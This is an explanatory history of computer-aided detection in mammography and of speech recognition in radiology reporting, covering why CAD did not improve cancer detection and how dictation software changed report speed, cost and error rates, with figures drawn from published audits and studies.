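*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the weakness of mammography CAD to false prompts, and says commercial products placed one or two on each case. It notes that the software alone was more sensitive than radiologists on test sets rich in cancers, which suggests that the problem was the prompts. The extra false alarms in Fenton's two studies support this view.

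But false alarms can't be the whole explanation. In Lehman's study, radiologists with CAD recalled no more healthy women than radiologists without it, so they must have dismissed nearly all the false prompts. If they had also acted on the correct prompts, they should have found more cancers.

Robert Nishikawa told Yeager (2012), in an interview for *In CAD We Trust?*, that radiologists find it hard to trust CAD software because they see so many false prompts for each useful one. He said that radiologists who do not take the prompts seriously will get little benefit from them.

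Nishikawa also explained why developers could not simply remove the false prompts. Radiologists notice many harmless areas that look suspicious. If the software is designed to mark only cancer, it will leave these areas unmarked, and a radiologist may conclude that it is missing cancers. Fewer prompts could therefore raise or lower radiologists' confidence in the software.

### Extra work and how radiologists responded

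In a study by Tchou and colleagues, summarised by Masud and colleagues, five radiologists read 267 cases. Looking at the CAD prompts added an average of 23 seconds (19%) to each reading and changed the radiologist's conclusion in only five cases. At 23 seconds each, 1,000 mammograms would take about six hours and 23 minutes longer to read.

This is direct evidence that CAD added work, but weaker evidence that the added work caused the failure, because spending more time on each mammogram should not by itself make a radiologist find fewer cancers. Time pressure might lead radiologists to hurry the first reading or skip over the prompts, but the study did not test this.

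AuntMinnie reports that Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast imaging consultancy in San Diego, suspected that some radiologists looked at the software's prompts before the images. That would save time, but the FDA's approval depended on radiologists reading the images first. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said that as the software improved, radiologists might have become complacent and stopped following up subtle masses, which the software marked less reliably than calcifications.

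A survey of 257 radiologists by Onega and colleagues suggests that many valued CAD for reassurance. According to Masud and colleagues, 55% thought it improved cancer detection and 65% thought it reassured the radiologist. The figures for double reading were 74% and 81%, yet 72% did not use it for screening. Radiologists preferred a colleague's help but usually worked with software, which took less staff time and brought in a fee.

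Reader behaviour has the strongest experimental support of these explanations, but it covers two opposite habits: ignoring the prompts and relying on their absence. Lehman's main results fit the first, and the results for the 107 radiologists fit the second. A mixture of both is also possible.

Nishikawa suggested that clinics review their missed cancers each year and check which ones the software had marked. He was almost certain they would find correct prompts that radiologists had ignored. If the software had marked most of the missed cancers, the main problem would be how radiologists used the prompts. If it had marked few, the software would need to improve, and clinics would also have to ask whether radiologists had treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer.

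### Why clinics kept using it

The payment may explain why clinics bought CAD before anyone knew whether it improved readings, and why they kept it afterwards, but it can't explain why CAD did not improve them. Radiology Business reports that researchers expected the consortium's studies to reduce CAD use. Instead, the share of digital mammography facilities using CAD barely changed, from 91.4% in 2008 to 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016.

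These figures show that the published evidence had little effect, but they do not show that money was the reason. Medicare's payment for each use of CAD fell from $16.50 in 2008 to about $7 by 2015, and use did not fall with it. But private insurers still paid more, and a clinic that had already bought the software had little to gain by switching it off.

Berry's editorial listed other reasons for CAD's use. Manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment, so clinics no longer had to seek it out. Radiologists found the prompts comforting and might hope that following them would help in a malpractice suit, though a prompt they had ignored could be used against them. A survey of clinics after 2018 would better test whether payment explained CAD's use, because by then clinics no longer earned a separate fee for it.

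Another criticism is that the products did not learn from practice. Developers trained the software before selling it, and it did not adjust when a prompt turned out to be false or when a woman with an unmarked mammogram later developed cancer. Radiologists also received little feedback, unless their clinics did the kind of review that Nishikawa recommended.

More feedback might have helped, but there is little evidence for this explanation. No study compared a CAD product that learned from use in its clinic with one that did not. Manufacturers released better versions, and by 2007 Doi estimated that false prompts for calcifications had fallen to a quarter of their 1993 level. Yet Lehman's study, which included mammograms from 2009, found no benefit. It did not compare products or versions, so it can't show whether the newest ones did better. Berry wanted developers to improve the software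 in experiments before exposing millions of women to it, which would have been harder if the software kept learning in clinics.

### Other programmes and other scans

Whether CAD is worth its cost also depends on what it replaces. In Gilbert's British trial, one reader with CAD detected nearly as many cancers as two readers. But according to an analysis of that trial cited by Masud and colleagues, replacing the second reader with CAD would cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women at busy screening units and £590 at small ones, because equipment, training and further tests would cost more than the programme saved on readers' time.

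A Japanese analysis by Sato and colleagues was more favourable. It judged single reading with CAD more cost-effective than double reading, though the result depended on how many women attended screening. Japan had too few radiologists to read every mammogram twice, so a tool that freed some of them was worth more there.

Changing how radiologists used the software could also affect the results. In a 2018 study by Benedikt and colleagues, 20 radiologists read 240 tomosynthesis cases with and without CAD that showed its findings from the start. They read 29.2% faster with it and were about as accurate. Tomosynthesis produces many images of each breast, so CAD can save more searching. But this reader study could not show whether radiologists would become less careful after months of working this way.

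Developers also built CAD for computed tomography (CT), to find nodules in the lungs and polyps (growths that can become cancerous) in the colon. In 2007, when Fenton published his first study, both uses were at an earlier stage than mammography CAD. The results from mammography may not apply to them. A CT scan can contain hundreds of cross-sections, and a small nodule may be visible on only a few, so a prompt can save a radiologist more searching than it does on a four-image mammogram. Lung nodules are also much more common than breast cancers at screening, so a radiologist would see correct prompts more often and have more reason to trust them. But most small nodules are harmless, and finding more of them can lead to further scans that don't benefit the patient.

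## Speech recognition replaces the typist, 1981 to the 2000s

When radiologists first dictated reports to a computer, accurate entry by voice took significantly longer than typing, according to Leeming, Porter and colleagues (1981) in *Computerized radiologic reporting with voice data-entry*. Speakers also needed careful diction and considerable patience to keep the error rate acceptable. The researchers thought better versions might one day compete with conventional reporting.

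### From single words to continuous speech

Early software needed a pause after each word and had a small vocabulary. The system Robbins, Horowitz and colleagues used in *Speech-controlled generation of radiology reports* (1987) could hold 1,000 words, and a single list of 900 was enough for about half of their reports. Kurzweil Applied Intelligence had launched its VoiceRad product for radiologists in 1986. Ten years later it dominated a tiny market, and most of its radiology sales were to military and veterans' hospitals, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Speech recognition companies hope radiologists embrace new products*. IBM's VoiceType, which also required pauses, got a lukewarm response, and radiologists told the company they would wait for software that could follow normal speech.

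Pauses between words help the software because silence shows where each word begins and ends. In continuous speech, neighbouring words run together and change each other's sound (Lai and Vergo, 1997, *MedSpeak*). Du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports in a multilingual South African teaching hospital*, date the first continuous programs to 1994. Some products recorded the whole dictation and transcribed it afterwards.

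On 12 September 1996 IBM launched MedSpeak, which it had developed with hospitals in New York and Boston. IBM called it the first commercial product to turn continuous speech into text while the user was still talking. According to Speech Technology's *MedSpeak Gives Radiologists Advantage*, it had a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The software cost $4,495 and needed a computer that cost about as much again. In *Voice recognition* (1998), Mehta, Dreyer and colleagues described their experience at Massachusetts General Hospital, one of IBM's partners, and called the technology "finally ready for prime time use".

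### How the software chose its words

Speech recognition software of this period cut the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measured how strong the sound was at different pitches in each slice. A model of speech sounds then estimated how well each slice matched each sound of the language, such as the "n" in "no". A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds in each word, sometimes in several versions. A language model built from a large collection of text estimated how likely the words were to follow one another.

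The software combined the results into one score for each possible sentence and printed the sentence with the highest score:

score = P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound. The second is the probability that those words would occur in a radiology report. MedSpeak estimated the second term from trigrams, or three-word sequences, so its estimate for each word depended on the two words before it. This helped it distinguish "two" from "to", and "colon" the organ from "colon" the punctuation mark.

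Radiology suits this method because radiologists often repeat the same phrases. Lai and Vergo measure a subject's difficulty by its perplexity, the number of equally likely words that could come next. Radiology has a lower perplexity than general English, so the software has fewer plausible words to confuse.

The same method can lose a word that changes the meaning. Suppose that a radiologist says "there is no sign of cancer" but swallows the "no". In this invented example, each score is relative to the lower value in its column:

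| Candidate sentence | Fit with the sound | Likelihood as radiology text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no sign of cancer | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| There is sign of cancer | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The language model rates the correct sentence as 20 times more likely than the wrong one, but the wrong one matches the sound 30 times better, so the software prints the opposite of what the radiologist meant. A language model that strongly favors common phrases can also cause the reverse error by inserting a "no" before an unusual finding.

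A spelling checker can't catch either mistake, because the software prints only correctly spelled words from its vocabulary. Ramaswamy, Chaljub and colleagues (2000), in *Continuous speech recognition in MR imaging reporting*, found that spelling errors fell from 3.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 words when their department changed from typists to software. But a misspelt "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) is still recognisable, whereas a report that has lost its "no" gives the referring doctor a false diagnosis of pneumothorax. Du Toit and colleagues list other substitutions that read almost naturally. "Liver carcinoma" became "severe carcinoma", and "spiculation", the radiating lines that can indicate cancer, became "speculation".

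### Claims of 99%, and what users measured

By 1999, according to du Toit and colleagues, makers were claiming up to 99% accuracy. IBM claimed 95% for MedSpeak, and its researchers measured about 97% in the finished product, though with only two speakers. Kanal, Hangiandreou and colleagues tested MedSpeak independently with six speakers, who each dictated 12 reports, and measured about 90% (*Initial evaluation of a continuous speech recognition program for radiology*, 2001).

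AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition provides speed cost benefit advantages* describes how researchers at Duke University checked ordinary dictations by radiologists who had used their speech recognition system for at least a year. The researchers compared these with reports that a transcription service typed on a day when the system crashed.

| Test | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Lai and Vergo, MedSpeak, two speakers | 97.0% |
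| Kanal and colleagues, MedSpeak, six speakers | about 90% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ordinary MRI dictation | 92.7% |
| Duke, software | 95.5% |
| Duke, transcription service | 99.8% |

Duke's figure for the software includes the speakers' own mistakes, and without them it would be 96.1%. The typists' figure is less certain because it comes from one day and only eight radiologists, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

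The Duke dictations averaged 159 words, so 95.5% accuracy meant about seven errors in each. Even at 99%, a report of that length would contain one or two errors, and the radiologist would have to read every word to find them. The typed reports had about one error in every five reports.

### What the transcriptionist had caught

A radiologist dictated about 100 reports a day, according to Lai and Vergo, and in large hospitals the typed versions often took a day to come back. By then the radiologist had dictated another 100. Many radiologists told the researchers they could no longer judge whether a report was right, so they mostly looked for typing errors before they signed. The transcriptionist was therefore often the last person to check that the text made sense.

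Experienced transcriptionists learned how each radiologist spoke. If a radiologist said "left" and then, more loudly, "right", the transcriptionist typed "right". A transcriptionist could also notice that a mass measured 3 millimetres in the body of the report and 3 centimetres in the conclusion, which software that looked at three words at a time could not detect. The radiologist Adam Flanders recalls in RSNA's *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports* that good transcriptionists flagged errors and omissions and sent the report back before releasing it.

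Transcriptionists also left a blank or a row of Xs where they could not make out a word, and the radiologist could find these at a glance. Speech recognition software printed its best guess, which looked like the rest of the text.

*Continuous speech transcription* (1997) told transcriptionists that they would not need new careers soon, because somebody still had to edit the text. Hospitals soon gave most of that editing to radiologists. *Vocal Discord* (Elsberry, 2000) reports that Beth Israel Medical Center in New York kept about a fifth of its transcriptionists and that New York University's hospitals cut theirs by 90%. Shands Hospital in Florida eliminated all six of its transcriptionist jobs.

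Supporters of self-editing argued that it made reports more accurate, because radiologists checked the text while the images were still in front of them. Andrew Litt, a neuroradiologist at New York University, told Elsberry that he now knew a report was correct when he signed it. But a radiologist points out in AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition* that people who have just dictated a sentence tend to read what they said instead of what is on the screen. Checking at once therefore helps radiologists notice a wrong finding, but may make them more likely to overlook a missing word.

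### Transcriptionist correction or self-editing

Hospitals that adopted speech recognition could keep their transcriptionists to correct the recognised text, which was the back-end route. Momenin, Abdollahi Mofakham and colleagues (2012), in *Voice Recognition vs Transcriptionist for Radiology Reporting and Progress in Report Quality Over Time*, compared reporting arrangements using chest X-ray reports from five radiologists, with 100 reports for each arrangement. When transcriptionists corrected the software's text, the error rate was slightly lower than for ordinary typing. When the radiologists corrected it themselves, the rate was 2.5 times higher. The sample was small and few of the errors were major, but the result suggests that the increase in errors came more from losing the transcriptionist than from introducing the software.

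Back-end correction had its own drawbacks. Johnson and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by Mohr and colleagues in endocrinology and psychiatry, in which staff who corrected recognised text were only 56% to 87% as productive as when they typed from the recording. Finding mistakes in a draft can take longer than typing a clean version. Weiss adds in *Speech recognition* that a hospital that keeps its transcriptionists saves less money and gets its reports back less predictably.

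Some departments let radiologists choose whether to correct their own reports. At Christiana Care in Delaware, about half of the radiologists edited most of their own reports and the other half sent theirs to transcriptionists. Weiss recommends this mixture because it lets radiologists who are struggling or short of time hand over the corrections.

### Faster reports

The main benefit was speed. At Massachusetts General Hospital, written reports had taken an average of 4.3 days to become available, and with MedSpeak they took an hour, according to AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition tech*. Other departments reported smaller but still large gains:

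| Average time to report | With typists | With speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| MRI section (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 87.8 hours | 43.6 hours |
| American military facility (Callaway, in Johnson and colleagues) | 89 hours | 19 hours |
| Finnish radiology department (Koivikko, in Johnson and colleagues) | 24.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Duke University | 35.7 hours | 26 hours |

The researchers did not all measure time between the same start and end points, so the rows are hard to compare. At Duke, the median with speech recognition was only 8.5 hours, which means a minority of reports waited a long time for approval.

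Speech recognition software could remove the wait for typing, but trainees' reports still had to wait for a senior radiologist's approval. In *Speech recognition and the creation of radiology reports*, Herman (2004) describes a teaching hospital where senior radiologists finished 90% of the reports they dictated themselves within an hour. Only 15% of reports that a trainee dictated first were ready in that time. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, the improvement in turnaround time at the University of North Carolina depended on radiologists' work habits, not their workload.

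Most of these are before-and-after comparisons, and many hospitals were installing digital image archives in the same years. Langer compared more than 40 radiology sites, according to Johnson and colleagues. At sites that used film, reports took 48.2 hours with typists and 15.5 with speech recognition. At sites with a digital archive, they took 13.3 hours with typists and 15.7 with speech recognition. The times varied so widely within each group that small differences mean little, but speech recognition seems to have saved no time where the archive had already removed the delays of handling film.

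Chestnut Hill Hospital in Philadelphia, where Weiss worked, made its changes at different times, so their effects are easier to separate. The average fell from about 72 hours to between 20 and 24 immediately after the department introduced speech recognition in 1998. The digital archive brought no further significant drop in its first six months. The average then fell below four hours after the radiologists reorganised their work, partly by having one of them stay until 7 pm.

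### Who saved and who paid

Duke had been paying $475,059 a year for transcription and spent $789,599 on its speech recognition system, so its researchers expected to recover the cost in 20 months. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $10,000 to replace typing that cost $12,000 a year. Herman cites a department that saved $1.7 million in five years.

Such calculations leave out the radiologist's time. Lai and Vergo timed four radiologists as they reported on real patients. Dictating, correcting and signing a report took 81 seconds with the old system and 109 seconds with MedSpeak, after at least five hours' practice. At 100 reports a day, the difference adds up to 47 minutes. Radiologists at Massachusetts General took 27.7% longer with MedSpeak. In Brooklyn, three radiologists took 139 seconds per report instead of 27, partly because they had to retrain the vocabulary and recover from crashes.

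Time per report understates the extra effort, because radiologists often shortened their reports. In the MRI section, the average length fell from 95 words to 60. Pezzullo, Tung and colleagues (2007), in *Voice Recognition Dictation*, found that reports took 50% longer to dictate even though they were 24% shorter, so each word took almost twice as long. They calculated that in their setting, at average salaries, the doctors' extra time cost more than the hospital saved on typists, making each report $6.10 more expensive than with conventional transcription, or $76,250 a year.

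Some practices did better. John Floyd, a partner in a large Iowa practice, said speech recognition had shortened reporting times there without making radiologists less productive, according to Health Imaging's *Speech recognition demonstrates fewer errors than transcribed reports*. Results depended heavily on macros, stored passages that the radiologist inserts with a word or two and then edits. In Weiss's example, the radiologist describes an aneurysm by replacing two phrases in a normal abdominal scan report, and has only those two phrases to proofread.

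Speech recognition usually benefited hospitals, but radiologists did the extra work of correcting text. Elsberry explains that hospitals had paid for transcription out of the technical part of the fee for each scan, while radiologists were paid from the professional part, which did not rise. Radiologists received no extra payment for the corrections, although Medicare paid clinics extra for using CAD.

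Christopher Sistrom, a radiologist at Shands, was more worried about the images. He told Elsberry that a radiologist might once have spent 30 seconds on a chest X-ray report, 25 of them looking at the film. With the software, the report might take two minutes, but the radiologist kept turning away from the image to operate the computer and correct the text. Sistrom feared that this would cause more errors in reading images, though he had not measured them.

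### How the software became standard

Speech recognition spread unevenly where its use was voluntary. Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania installed it in 2004 but kept the old dictation system running. Six months later, half of the radiologists used the software for 80% to 90% of their reports and the other half for 30% or less. Weiss blames the department for never setting a date to end conventional dictation.

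Shands had given its radiologists no such choice. When Sistrom surveyed them, they estimated that a report took 1.4 times as long as before, yet 80% said they would not go back. Herman advised departments to make clear from the start that the transcriptionists would not return. Digital archives added to the pressure, because referring doctors could now see the images as soon as the radiologist could. Michael Abiri, head of radiology at Beth Israel, warned that if reports arrived late, these doctors would start to ask why they needed radiologists.

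Krishnaraj, Lee and Laws (2008) wrote in *Impact of Voice Recognition (VR) System on Radiology Report Turnaround Time (RTT)* that radiology departments had only recently begun to adopt speech recognition more widely. By 2012, using the software without a transcriptionist had become standard because it cost less, according to AuntMinnie's *Errors in reports are a 'sleeping giant of a problem'*.

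## Errors in dictated reports, measured from 2006 to 2018

In 2002, a year after Aberdeen Royal Infirmary in Scotland introduced speech recognition, doctors there complained that radiology reports contained more mistakes than before. McGurk and colleagues checked one week's reports from May 2002 and published their results in 2008. According to AuntMinnie, they found uncorrected errors in 4.8% of the reports that radiologists had dictated to the software (56 of 1,160) and in 2.1% of those that transcriptionists had typed (15 of 727).

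Other researchers have since checked signed reports in a similar way and found error rates from about 2% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted as an error, which scans they chose and who had corrected the text.

### Software compared with typists

Sarah Basma and colleagues in Toronto checked 615 breast imaging reports from 2009 and 2010 for major errors, meaning those that affected the understanding of the report or the patient's care. They found at least one in 23% of the reports that radiologists had dictated to software (70 of 308) and in 4% of the typed ones (12 of 307).

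Diagnostic Imaging's *Speech Recognition Brings Breast Imaging Report Errors* describes eight times as many errors with speech recognition. Yee's *Study* gives counts of 85 major errors with speech recognition and 14 with the other method, about six times as many. The figure of eight is adjusted for the radiologists' rank, their first language and the type of scan, and is probably an odds ratio. Only 11 of the 33 people who dictated used both methods, so differences between the people could also explain some of the gap.

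At Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town, du Toit and colleagues compared 300 reports produced with speech recognition software and 300 typed reports, all from March 2010, about six weeks after the software had come into full use. One reviewer searched for errors, and three senior radiologists then agreed on which were clinically significant. Such errors appeared in 9.6% of the software reports and 2.3% of the typed ones. The typed reports had the lower rate even though the department had only two typists for more than 160,000 examinations a year, and neither spoke English as a first language.

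None of these researchers assigned reports to a method at random. The Tygerberg radiologists chose their own method and may have preferred one for difficult cases. Still, in all three comparisons the software's error rates were two to six times the typists'. According to Health Imaging, however, John Floyd told the 2007 RSNA meeting that the software's error rates at his Iowa practice did not differ significantly from the typists' and might even be lower. This was a conference talk about a single practice, but it suggests that the gap may not be inevitable.

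### Audits of signed reports

Most other researchers had no typed reports for comparison and counted the errors that remained after signing. In 2006, Ronald Dolin reviewed 395 reports by 41 senior radiologists at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia. He found 239 errors, spread across 37% of the reports. Forty of the errors, or 17%, were significant, meaning that they altered or obscured the meaning of a sentence. They can have affected at most 40 reports, or about 10%. AuntMinnie's *Speech recognition technology shows double-digit error rate* confuses the share of errors with the share of reports when it opens by claiming that almost one in five signed reports had a significant error.

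Leslie Quint and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked 256 CT reports on patients whose cases came up at chest cancer meetings. They counted only errors that could convey incorrect or confusing information, and found 96 in 59 reports. Those 59 are 23% of the total, although AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* gives the published figure as 22%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Error rate analysis proves vital to improve speech recognition* describes a study in which Maria Twomey and colleagues at Cork University Hospital in Ireland reviewed 350 CT reports on cancer patients.

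In the largest audit by far, 13 transcriptionists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota proofread a random 5% of each radiologist's signed reports every month for 40 months. They checked 213,977 reports by 147 radiologists (Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, 2015).

The table shows these results for reports made with speech recognition, and Zhou and colleagues' results for notes outside radiology. "Serious" stands for each study's own term, such as major, material or clinically significant.

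| Study | Sample | Any error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGurk, Aberdeen | 1,160 reports, 2002 | 4.8% | None judged to change treatment |
| Dolin, Philadelphia | 395 reports, 2006 | 37% | At most 10% |
| Quint, Michigan | 256 CT reports, 2006–2008 | Not counted | 22% |
| Basma, Toronto | 308 breast reports, 2009–2010 | 52% | 23% |
| du Toit, Cape Town | 300 reports, 2010 | 25.6% | 9.6% |
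| Twomey, Cork | 350 CT reports, 2008–2011 | 12% | 3% |
| Ringler, Mayo Clinic | 213,977 reports, 2011–2014 | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Zhou, Boston and Colorado | 217 clinical notes, 2016 | 42.4% | 7.8% |

### Why the figures differ

The error rate for the same set of reports can vary greatly depending on whether minor errors are counted. Leaving them out lowers the rate from 52% to 23% in Basma's study of breast imaging reports, and from 9.7% to 1.9% in Ringler's study. The 52% figure comes from HealthExec's *AJR: Speech recognition linked with errors in half of breast imaging reports*; most accounts quote only the 23%.

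Researchers also disagreed about which errors are serious. At the Mayo Clinic, transcriptionists called an error material if they couldn't readily tell what the radiologist had meant. This rule catches nonsense but can miss a wrong sentence that reads well. If the software drops the "no" from "no fracture" and nothing else in the report contradicts the result, a transcriptionist has no reason to suspect an error. The 1.9% figure therefore probably undercounts the errors most likely to mislead a referring doctor.

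Basma defined major errors more broadly. The 85 she counted in the software reports included 11 errors of punctuation and seven of verb tense or plurals, but only two cases of a missing or added "no". Dolin decided alone which errors were significant, and several people in his audience objected that he had left out too many.

Reviewers who have only the text of a report will miss errors that read plausibly. Quint's group also looked at the scans, so it could notice when a report gave the wrong side of the body. Zhou's group listened to the dictation recordings.

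Error rates also differ greatly by type of scan. Ringler and colleagues calculated that a report on a cross-sectional scan, such as CT or MRI, was 3.4 times as likely to contain an error as an X-ray report. They considered this consistent with *Non-Clinical Errors Using Voice Recognition Dictation Software for Radiology Reports* (Chang, Strahan and Jolley, 2010), an audit of 19 radiologists in Melbourne. In Toronto, 35% of breast MRI reports made with speech recognition software had a major error, compared with 15% of mammography reports.

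The likely reason is length, which Ringler's group did not measure. An audit in the Scottish health service found that long and complicated reports were most at risk of errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Long reports prone to speech recognition errors*. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between the length of a note and its number of errors per 100 words. Long reports may therefore contain more errors because they have more words, even if the error rate per word is no higher.

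This helps explain the high error rates from Michigan and Toronto, since both groups took their reports from cancer meetings, where cases tend to be complex. A department that mostly reads X-rays should expect a lower rate, even with the same software and radiologists.

### What each reader removes

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of proofreading by comparing the recording of each note with the software's text, the transcriptionist's correction and the version the doctor signed.

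| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 96.3% | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58.1% | 14.7% |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 42.4% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionist's review reduced the number of errors by 94%, and the doctor's review reduced the remainder by 29%. The doctor's review reduced clinically significant errors by more, from 41 to 21. In one note, the doctor had prescribed 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software left out "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the doctor signed the note.

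These doctors received text that someone had already corrected, while radiologists who edit their own reports start with uncorrected text. In the chest X-ray study by Momenin and colleagues, removing the transcriptionist raised the error rate, although only three of the 200 self-edited reports contained a major error.

### How small error rates add up

Even accurate software and careful proofreading can leave errors in a large share of reports. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of emergency department charts in which the software got 98.5% of words right. Suppose that a radiologist dictates 150 words to such software, and that each word has the same 1.5% chance of being wrong, whatever happens to the other words. The chance that the whole report is correct is:

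0.985¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10

If each word of a 150-word report had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 10% of reports would need no correction, and the average report would contain 2.25 errors. If the radiologist caught nine errors in ten, the chance that a word was still wrong would fall to 0.15%. About 20% of signed reports would then contain at least one error (1 − 0.9985¹⁵⁰).

The result depends heavily on the length of the report and the care of the proofreader:

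| Share of errors caught | 50-word report | 150-word report | 300-word report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 36% | 59% |
| 90% | 7% | 20% | 36% |
| 95% | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the radiologist is equally likely to catch each one. In practice, errors cluster, because some speakers mumble and some reports are full of unusual terms. In one comparison with software, a transcription service made 33 errors in 153 reports. If those errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 30 reports, but they affected only 21, according to AuntMinnie. The calculation therefore probably overstates the share of reports with an error.

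Proofreading can be uneven too. A radiologist who corrects nine reports perfectly and signs the tenth unread also catches about 90% of errors. Only about 9% of signed reports would then contain errors, with an average of two or three each.

In 2009 a product manager at Nuance, which made the PowerScribe software used in Philadelphia and Michigan, recommended a threshold lower than 98.5%. Radiologists whose recognition accuracy was 95% or better would edit their own reports, and transcriptionists would edit everyone else's. At 95% accuracy, a radiologist would have to catch 97% of the errors for at least 80% of 150-word reports to be free of errors.

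### Accent, seniority and practice

Studies have produced different results on whether people who dictate in a second language make more errors. In Aberdeen, 5.9% of the reports that second-language speakers dictated to the software had errors, compared with 4.2% for native speakers. When transcriptionists typed the reports, the figures were 1.8% and 2.2%, which suggests that the software caused the problem rather than the speakers' English. Du Toit and colleagues also found a higher rate for second-language speakers, 27.6% against 19.5%, but did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. Quint and Basma found no significant difference.

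Differences in software, training and groups of speakers could all contribute to the disagreement. First language is also a poor measure of how well the software recognizes someone's speech. The radiologists in Cork found that it had trouble recognizing their Irish accents and did better when they gave troublesome words an American pronunciation. Noise may matter too, since the Aberdeen radiologists had fewer errors in quiet rooms, especially when they used the software.

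Seniority seems to make little difference to error rates, perhaps because training in reading scans does not improve proofreading. In Aberdeen, the most junior trainees had errors in 2.7% of their reports, senior trainees in 5.2% and fully qualified radiologists in 3.6%, with typed and software reports combined. Neither Basma nor du Toit found a significant effect of seniority.

Practice with the software did not reliably help either. When du Toit and colleagues checked another 300 reports four years later, 24.3% contained an error, almost the same share as before. Clinically significant errors fell from 9.6% to 6%, but chance could explain the change. The department was still using the same version of the software, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of the radiologists' experience. However, radiologists could choose a typist in 2010, and by 2014 typing was no longer routine, so the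 later reports may include some from people who had avoided the software.

Momenin and colleagues found that the error rate was 1.5 times as high two years after the software was introduced as it was after three months. In Aberdeen, repeated audits found errors in 4.3% of reports in 2002, 3.3% in 2004 and 4.1% in 2008. The rate was almost the same at the end of those six years as at the start, although AuntMinnieEurope's *Carry on speaking to your machines, U.K. study urges* presents the audits with the message that radiologists make fewer mistakes the more they use the software.

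### Why radiologists miss their own errors

Quint's group asked the 106 faculty radiologists in its department what percentage of the department's signed reports contained errors that could confuse or mislead. Of the 88 who answered, 55 estimated 10% or less, and only eight chose 20–30%, the range that included the measured rate. A larger share, 79%, put their own rate at 10% or less. One colleague then checked 100 of his or her own reports and found significant errors in 25.

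The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because the survey asked about all reports, while the 22% error rate came from long CT reports on cancer patients. If X-ray reports have errors 3.4 times less often than CT reports, as at the Mayo Clinic, their rate would be about 6.5%. A department whose reports were half X-rays and half CT scans would have a rate of about 14%. By that rough estimate, most of the radiologists still guessed too low, but by less than in the published comparison.

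Quint thought that the error rate was probably high partly because radiologists didn't realize how common errors were. A radiologist who expects errors in one report in 20 has less reason to read each one closely than a radiologist who expects them in one in five.

Radiologists who check a report immediately after dictating it also tend to read what they meant to say, which du Toit and colleagues call a "recency" effect. Twomey made the same point about missing words, which radiologists easily supply from memory. Radiologists in Cork signed two-thirds of their erroneous reports between 4 pm and 6 pm, which Twomey blamed on tiredness and haste. But radiologists may sign a large share of all their reports in those hours, in which case the error rate would be no higher than in the morning.

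A second reader does not always catch the errors. In Cork, 60% of the errors were in reports that both a trainee and a supervisor had handled. Twomey suspected that supervisors changed the trainees' text and signed without rereading it. But in Michigan, 18% of reports by a trainee and a faculty member had significant errors, compared with 24% of those by faculty alone. The Cork figure does not contradict this, because a trainee and a supervisor may have handled more than 60% of all reports there.

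In Zhou's study, 16 of the 217 signed notes still contained blanks, marked with question marks, that transcriptionists had left for the doctor to fill in. Memory can't explain why a doctor would overlook these, so at least some of the doctors had probably signed without reading the notes.

Careful proofreading can catch dangerous errors. In *That Would Have Been Bad* (2025), Clark, Owen and colleagues filmed ten radiologists in Wales as they reported on real scans. One of them dictated a chest CT report for more than four minutes, then spent about a minute checking the text and made seven corrections. The software had dropped the "no" from a statement about enlarged lymph nodes, which can be a sign of cancer, and the radiologist put it back.

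### Templates

Templates, like macros, supply standard text, which leaves fewer words for the software to misrecognize. Hawkins and colleagues tested this at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. Their first study, from 2012, found that prefilling a standard report changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time, according to the review *Structured reporting in radiology*.

The hospital then spent 18 months writing structured reports for the whole department, with set headings and only the statements needed for a diagnosis. Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, checked 644 of these reports against the recordings and compared the results with those of the earlier study, which had used the same software version.

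| Share of reports with at least one | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error other than grammar | 33% | 26% |
| Omission that changed the meaning | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Leftover standard text that contradicted the dictation | 3.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement was largest for errors that could mislead a doctor. But templates had caused some of these errors, because a radiologist who described an abnormality could forget to delete the standard sentence saying that the organ was normal. Better templates reduced these contradictions, which would not have occurred with a typist working from a recording.

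AuntMinnie reports that 37% of structured reports still contained errors, though about half of the errors were minor slips of grammar or punctuation. It also reports that nonsense phrases became more common. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the department could have contributed to the improvement.

*Skeletal development of the hand and wrist*, a study of bone age assessment, found 11 typing or recognition errors in 48 reports made with the usual printed atlas and none in 48 made with a digital tool. Bone age reporting can be automated more thoroughly because the task is narrow and the reports are more predictable than most radiology reports.

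### Microphones, audits and delayed proofreading

At the Mayo Clinic, the error rate was about the same before and after a microphone upgrade. One reason may be that many of the errors came from typing, which a better microphone can't prevent. About 60% of the immaterial errors were misspellings, which the software doesn't produce on its own, so Ringler and colleagues concluded that many radiologists preferred typing to dictating.

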